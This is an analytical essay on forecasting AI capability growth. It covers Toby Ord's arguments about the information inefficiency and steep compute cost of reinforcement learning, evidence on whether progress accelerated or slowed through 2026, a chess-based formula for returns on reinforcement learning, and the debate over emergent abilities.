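Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in late 2025 that training on known answers would soon become too expensive as well. His first argument, in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), is about information. Late in pretraining, each new token gives the model about 3 bits of information that it couldn't predict. In reinforcement learning, the model writes a whole attempt and then learns only whether it was right. If it succeeds with probability $p$, the result carries

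$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This is 1 bit when the model succeeds half the time, 0.47 bits at 90% and 0.08 bits at 99%. With attempts of more than 10,000 tokens, the model gets less than 0.0001 bits per token, about 30,000 times less than in pretraining. For software tasks that take an agent a million tokens, the figure is another hundred times lower.

Thinking about ordinary text has the same weakness. In the first row of the table, the model writes 32,000 tokens to learn from a single next token. If that token carries about 3 bits, the model again gets about 0.0001 bits per token it writes.

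Ord suspects that reinforcement learning succeeds despite this because it teaches a few things in great depth. DeepMind's Atari agents became superhuman at individual games, but training on one game usually made it harder to learn another. He therefore expects language models to keep improving in the subjects developers choose for training, with fewer unplanned gains elsewhere. This is close to the forecast if models need checkable answers.

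His second argument, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (Ord), comes from two charts that OpenAI published with its first reasoning model, o1. In one, using 100 times more compute to answer each question (inference compute) raised accuracy on the AIME from about 20% to about 80%, or 30 points for each tenfold increase. In the other, using 100 times more compute for reinforcement learning raised accuracy from about 33% to 66%, or roughly 16 points for each tenfold increase. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take about four tenfold increases in reinforcement learning compute, or 10,000 times more. In general, matching an $r$-fold increase in inference compute takes about $r^2$ times more compute for reinforcement learning.

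Two later comparisons fit this rule. OpenAI gave o3 about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, and o3 needed about a third as many tokens to reach the same score. GPT-5 needed about a third as many tokens as o3 on tests of programming and science, which would fit another tenfold increase, though OpenAI has not published how much reinforcement learning it used.

Reinforcement learning was cheap to scale up at first because it was such a small part of the cost of training. If it costs 1% as much as pretraining, ten times more of it raises the total training cost from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pretraining. Once the two cost the same, another tenfold increase raises the total from 2 to 11 times the cost of pretraining, a 5.5-fold increase. Ord estimated in November 2025 that reinforcement learning had already grown about a million-fold while at most doubling the cost of training.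 He expected "another jump or two" before further growth became expensive. Developers could still let models think for longer, but that would make each use of the model cost more.

### Replies to Ord

The information argument sets an upper limit on how much a model could learn, and Ord warns against reading too much into it. The bits also differ in value. Learning whether a proof works is more useful than learning how a stranger worded a hasty comment, and pretraining includes many such comments. Developers can also provide more than one bit by scoring partial success, although a model may not be able to use much of the extra detail.

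A stronger reply is that the exchange rate of 10,000 to 100 can change. The o1 chart shows one training method applied to one base model. A better method can shift the whole curve, as o1's did. According to Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, o1's large gain over GPT-4o came from a new kind of training that took little extra training compute. A better base model could also make the curve steeper, as the chess study described below found.

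Ord's argument about cost still holds despite these replies. However steep the curve is, the compute used for reinforcement learning can't keep growing much faster than a company's total compute once it is a large share of that total.

### The acceleration of 2024

Progress sped up when reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI scored 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 on its capabilities index, and fitted two joined straight lines to the 17 that set a new record. The best score rose by 8.3 points per year until April 8, 2024, and by 15.5 points per year afterwards. The 90% intervals are 6 to 11 points for the earlier rate and 13 to 18 for the later one, so the speedup is fairly certain, although it could be anywhere from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold.

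The date of the break is puzzling because even its 90% interval ends in August, and OpenAI didn't release its first reasoning model, o1-preview, until that September. The method could explain this because it requires the two lines to meet. If scores jumped in September, the steeper line would have to start earlier to reach them. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) avoids this problem by fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models. Reasoning models started higher and then improved about two to three times as fast. Developers also increased inference compute and reinforcement learning in the same months, so the comparison can't separate the effects of these changes.

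There is also a dispute about whether the index can measure acceleration at all. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares it with IQ, where nobody knows whether the step from 85 to 100 is as large as the step from 130 to 145. The index assumes that every benchmark converts ability into scores through the same S-shaped curve. People also design new benchmarks to separate the models available at the time. If that practice changed in 2024, both the index and METR's time horizons could bend upwards without any change in the models' true rate of progress. This is a good reason not to treat the two measures as independent evidence, but it would be quite a coincidence if benchmark design changed just as reasoning models arrived.

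We can't tell from the acceleration whether Ord is right, because he agrees that reinforcement learning produced large gains while it used little compute. A harder test of his view is the pace of progress after reinforcement learning's compute use caught up with pretraining's.

### Did progress slow down again?

In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning took 6 × 10²³ operations, about 170 times less than the largest training runs. If developers kept multiplying this compute by ten every three to five months, as OpenAI apparently had between o1 and o3, they would reach the scale of the largest runs in 7 to 11 months. Growth would then fall to about fourfold a year, the rate for training compute as a whole, and progress might slow as well.

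Reinforcement learning compute seems to have caught up with pretraining compute roughly on schedule, at least at one company. Ord cites a chart from xAI's July 2025 launch of Grok 4, which suggests that the company used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. (Epoch AI's notes on the model give a range of 10% to 100% of pretraining compute.) But the forecast's starting point was probably too high. It assumed that R1 generated about 2 trillion tokens during reinforcement learning, but R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts, at no more than 65,536 tokens each, can't have totaled more than about 350 billion. Reinforcement learning may therefore have had more room to grow cheaply than the forecast assumed.

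The forecast of slower progress has been less accurate. In January, METR (2026) estimated that time horizons had doubled about every 196 days over the whole period it studied and every 131 days since 2023. A forum post from around the same time, *METR Time Horizons*, predicted that growth would slow during 2026 and return to one doubling every seven months in 2027, because reinforcement learning could not keep growing so fast for much more than another year. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or 110 days. At that rate the horizon grows tenfold a year, compared with 3.3-fold if it doubles every seven months.

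A simple comparison of two models is less conclusive. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had a time horizon of 4.8 hours on METR's older tasks, and a year later the best public models reached 27 hours on the new ones. That 5.6-fold increase falls between what the two rates would give. But the new tasks are harder, which probably makes the growth look smaller than it was, and the uncertainty range for Opus 4.5 ran from under 2 hours to about 20 hours. The comparison shows no clear slowdown, though it couldn't reliably reveal a mild one.

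One likely reason progress continued is that pretraining, which Ord's argument assumed had stalled, started improving again. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reported the prediction error of 13 base models on a fixed set of OpenAI's own code. The error was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for the newest models. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the error fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. Getting from 0.91 to 0.80 would take five years at the earlier rate and less than nine months at the later one.

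*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) takes the figures as evidence against a plateau. The same figures also show that Ord's premise was reasonable when he wrote. As thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the error barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so most of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later training and the shift to reasoning.

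Ord suspects that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it, and the test set is small. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens when it moved from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. If the published figures aren't corrected for this, the earlier period could look flatter than it was, because prediction error per token rises when each token covers more text. But this change came in 2024, so it can't explain a fall that began in 2026.

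AI's contribution to its own development is another possible reason. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes an 11-week METR investigation of Anthropic. METR's best guess was that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (range 1.3 to 3 times). It found that extra compute did not explain the speedup, and attributed about 80% of it to Anthropic's use of AI in research. Anthropic removed most of the supporting evidence from the public version, so readers must rely heavily on METR's judgement. If METR is right, forecasts based only on compute will be too low. AI could also ease the other two limits by writing new problems, checkers and rationales.

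### Whether the gains reach subjects without checkers

Epoch AI warns that the faster progress it found may be confined to subjects where programs can check answers, because the three measures that sped up depend mainly on mathematics and programming. A fourth measure, based on unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, improved at a steady rate. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, so developers probably hadn't trained models for anything quite like it.

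This is weak evidence for the warning. WeirdML tasks are scored automatically, so a lack of checkers can't explain the steady rate. The result better fits narrow transfer from the particular tasks developers trained their models on. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect.

METR's November update included tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Both results fit the idea that models need checkable answers to learn, but judgement may also be harder to learn from any kind of training. To tell these explanations apart, METR would have to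 repeat the tasks over several years and see whether the gap grows.

Agents' results inside OpenAI are also uneven, but they don't closely follow how easy the work is to check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that agents succeeded on their own at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, 35% in launching them, and 25% in writing the code that serves models to users. Developers can test serving code automatically, yet it had the lowest success rate of the three. The difficulty of the task and the need to know OpenAI's own systems probably matter too.

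The same data show a large gap between benchmarks and daily work. In October, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Their time horizon on this work was therefore about three hours or slightly less, compared with up to 27 hours for public models on METR's tasks. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is widening. By his reading, the length of task that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. Five months is a short period, and researchers may hand over harder tasks as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. Still, a forecast of real work should not simply extend METR's curve. That curve also depends on written reasoning, since time horizons without it have grown much more slowly.

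### Predicting the return on reinforcement learning

A forecaster would like to know how much reinforcement learning will add before anyone pays for it. The chess study from July 2026, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, offers a formula. The researchers tried 36 combinations of pretraining on human games and reinforcement learning on puzzles, with models of 20 million to 680 million parameters. A model earned a reward only if every move in its solution was right, and the share of puzzles it solved on one attempt followed

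$$R = f(L) + g(N,T)\,\left(\log_{10} C - \log_{10} C_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

Here $L$ is the prediction error after pretraining, and $f(L)$ is the score the model reaches with a reference amount of reinforcement learning, $C_{\text{ref}}$. The slope $g$ is the gain from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute $C$, and it depends on the numbers of parameters $N$ and pretraining tokens $T$.

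Suppose a forecaster finds that the reference compute takes model A to 40% and model B, which had more pretraining, to 50%. If A gains 5 points from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, it needs 100 times as much to reach B's 50%. If B gains 8 points from each tenfold increase, the same 100-fold increase would take it to 66%.

The rank correlation between prediction error and the score after reinforcement learning ranged in magnitude from 0.93 at the smallest amount of compute to 0.99 at the largest. Prediction error correlated less strongly with scores before reinforcement learning. The slope rose with the number of pretraining tokens (a correlation of 0.84) and depended less on model size. Bansal and colleagues similarly found that extra mathematical text helped more than a larger model did.

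As total compute grew, the best share for reinforcement learning also rose, from 5% to 32% for the 20-million-parameter model. The formula puts that share at about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters and 28% for one with 680 million. Reinforcement learning and pretraining therefore seem to work best when they grow together. This makes Ord's 10,000-to-100 comparison less worrying, since developers don't have to rely on growth in reinforcement learning alone. But it also means that a stall in pretraining would reduce the gains from all later training.

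The formula predicts success on a single attempt. With 16 attempts, the larger models gained almost nothing from reinforcement learning, and more pretraining was often a better use of compute. On easy puzzles, training mostly reinforced correct moves that the model already rated as likely. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it also reinforced wrong moves. The models learned to consider more options at each move but not to look further ahead, and they struggled to find sequences of more than five moves. Scores on single attempts could therefore rise even if the model still can't reason through longer problems.

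The researchers saw the same pattern in mathematics with a 1-billion-parameter language model, taken at 14 points in its pretraining between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens. They had fine-tuned it on worked solutions before reinforcement learning. The chess models also learned from written reasoning before reinforcement learning, but it didn't come from a stronger player. A pretrained chess model generated possible continuations, a program arranged them as a search, and the model learned to finish with the puzzle's known solution. Nobody has shown that the formula also holds for thoughts on ordinary text.

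Applying the formula to frontier models also means extrapolating from the largest chess runs, at around 10²⁰ operations, to more than 10²⁶. The formula's straight line must eventually bend, because no model can solve more than 100% of the puzzles. OpenAI's figures still suggest that frontier forecasts need both of the formula's terms. Prediction error hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 while reasoning improved enormously, so a forecast based on prediction error alone would have missed most of the improvement.

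### Smooth progress and sudden abilities

Even with a good formula for average progress, a forecaster may not be able to predict when a particular ability will appear. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, a 2022 paper by Jason Wei and colleagues, calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' scores. Its examples include arithmetic and the benefit from chain-of-thought prompting.

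In reply, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. A test of multi-digit arithmetic usually gives no credit for an answer with one wrong digit. When they gave partial credit for nearly right answers, the same models' scores rose smoothly with size.

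Errors that build up over many steps have the same effect. If a model gets each step right with probability $p$ and never corrects a mistake, it solves an $n$-step problem with probability $p^n$.

| Accuracy per step | 10-step problem | 100-step problem |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | practically 0% |
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

As accuracy per step improves from 80% to 95%, the model goes from rarely solving 10-step problems to solving most of them, while its score on 100-step problems stays close to zero. Over the next five points, that score rises to 90%. Someone who tested only the 100-step problems would report a sudden new ability.

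Schaeffer and colleagues were right that a sharp rise in scores doesn't require a sharp change inside the model. But the jump is real for anyone who needs the whole answer to be correct, since a 100-step calculation with one mistake is usually useless. The dispute was therefore partly about which quantity to forecast.

For METR's time horizon to double every 3.6 months, the error rate per step would have to fall about tenfold a year under Sinha and colleagues' formula, unless some of the growth comes from better recovery from mistakes.

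Forecasters still can't use prediction error to predict how accurate a model will be on a particular kind of step when the ability is new. OpenAI acknowledges that nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which level of error. It saw only afterwards that GPT-4 had become good enough at chain-of-thought reasoning to make further training in it worthwhile. Forecasters can get some warning by sampling many times. A model with 95% accuracy per step solves a 100-step problem about once in 170 attempts, so several hundred attempts would probably reveal the ability while the ordinary score was still below 1%.
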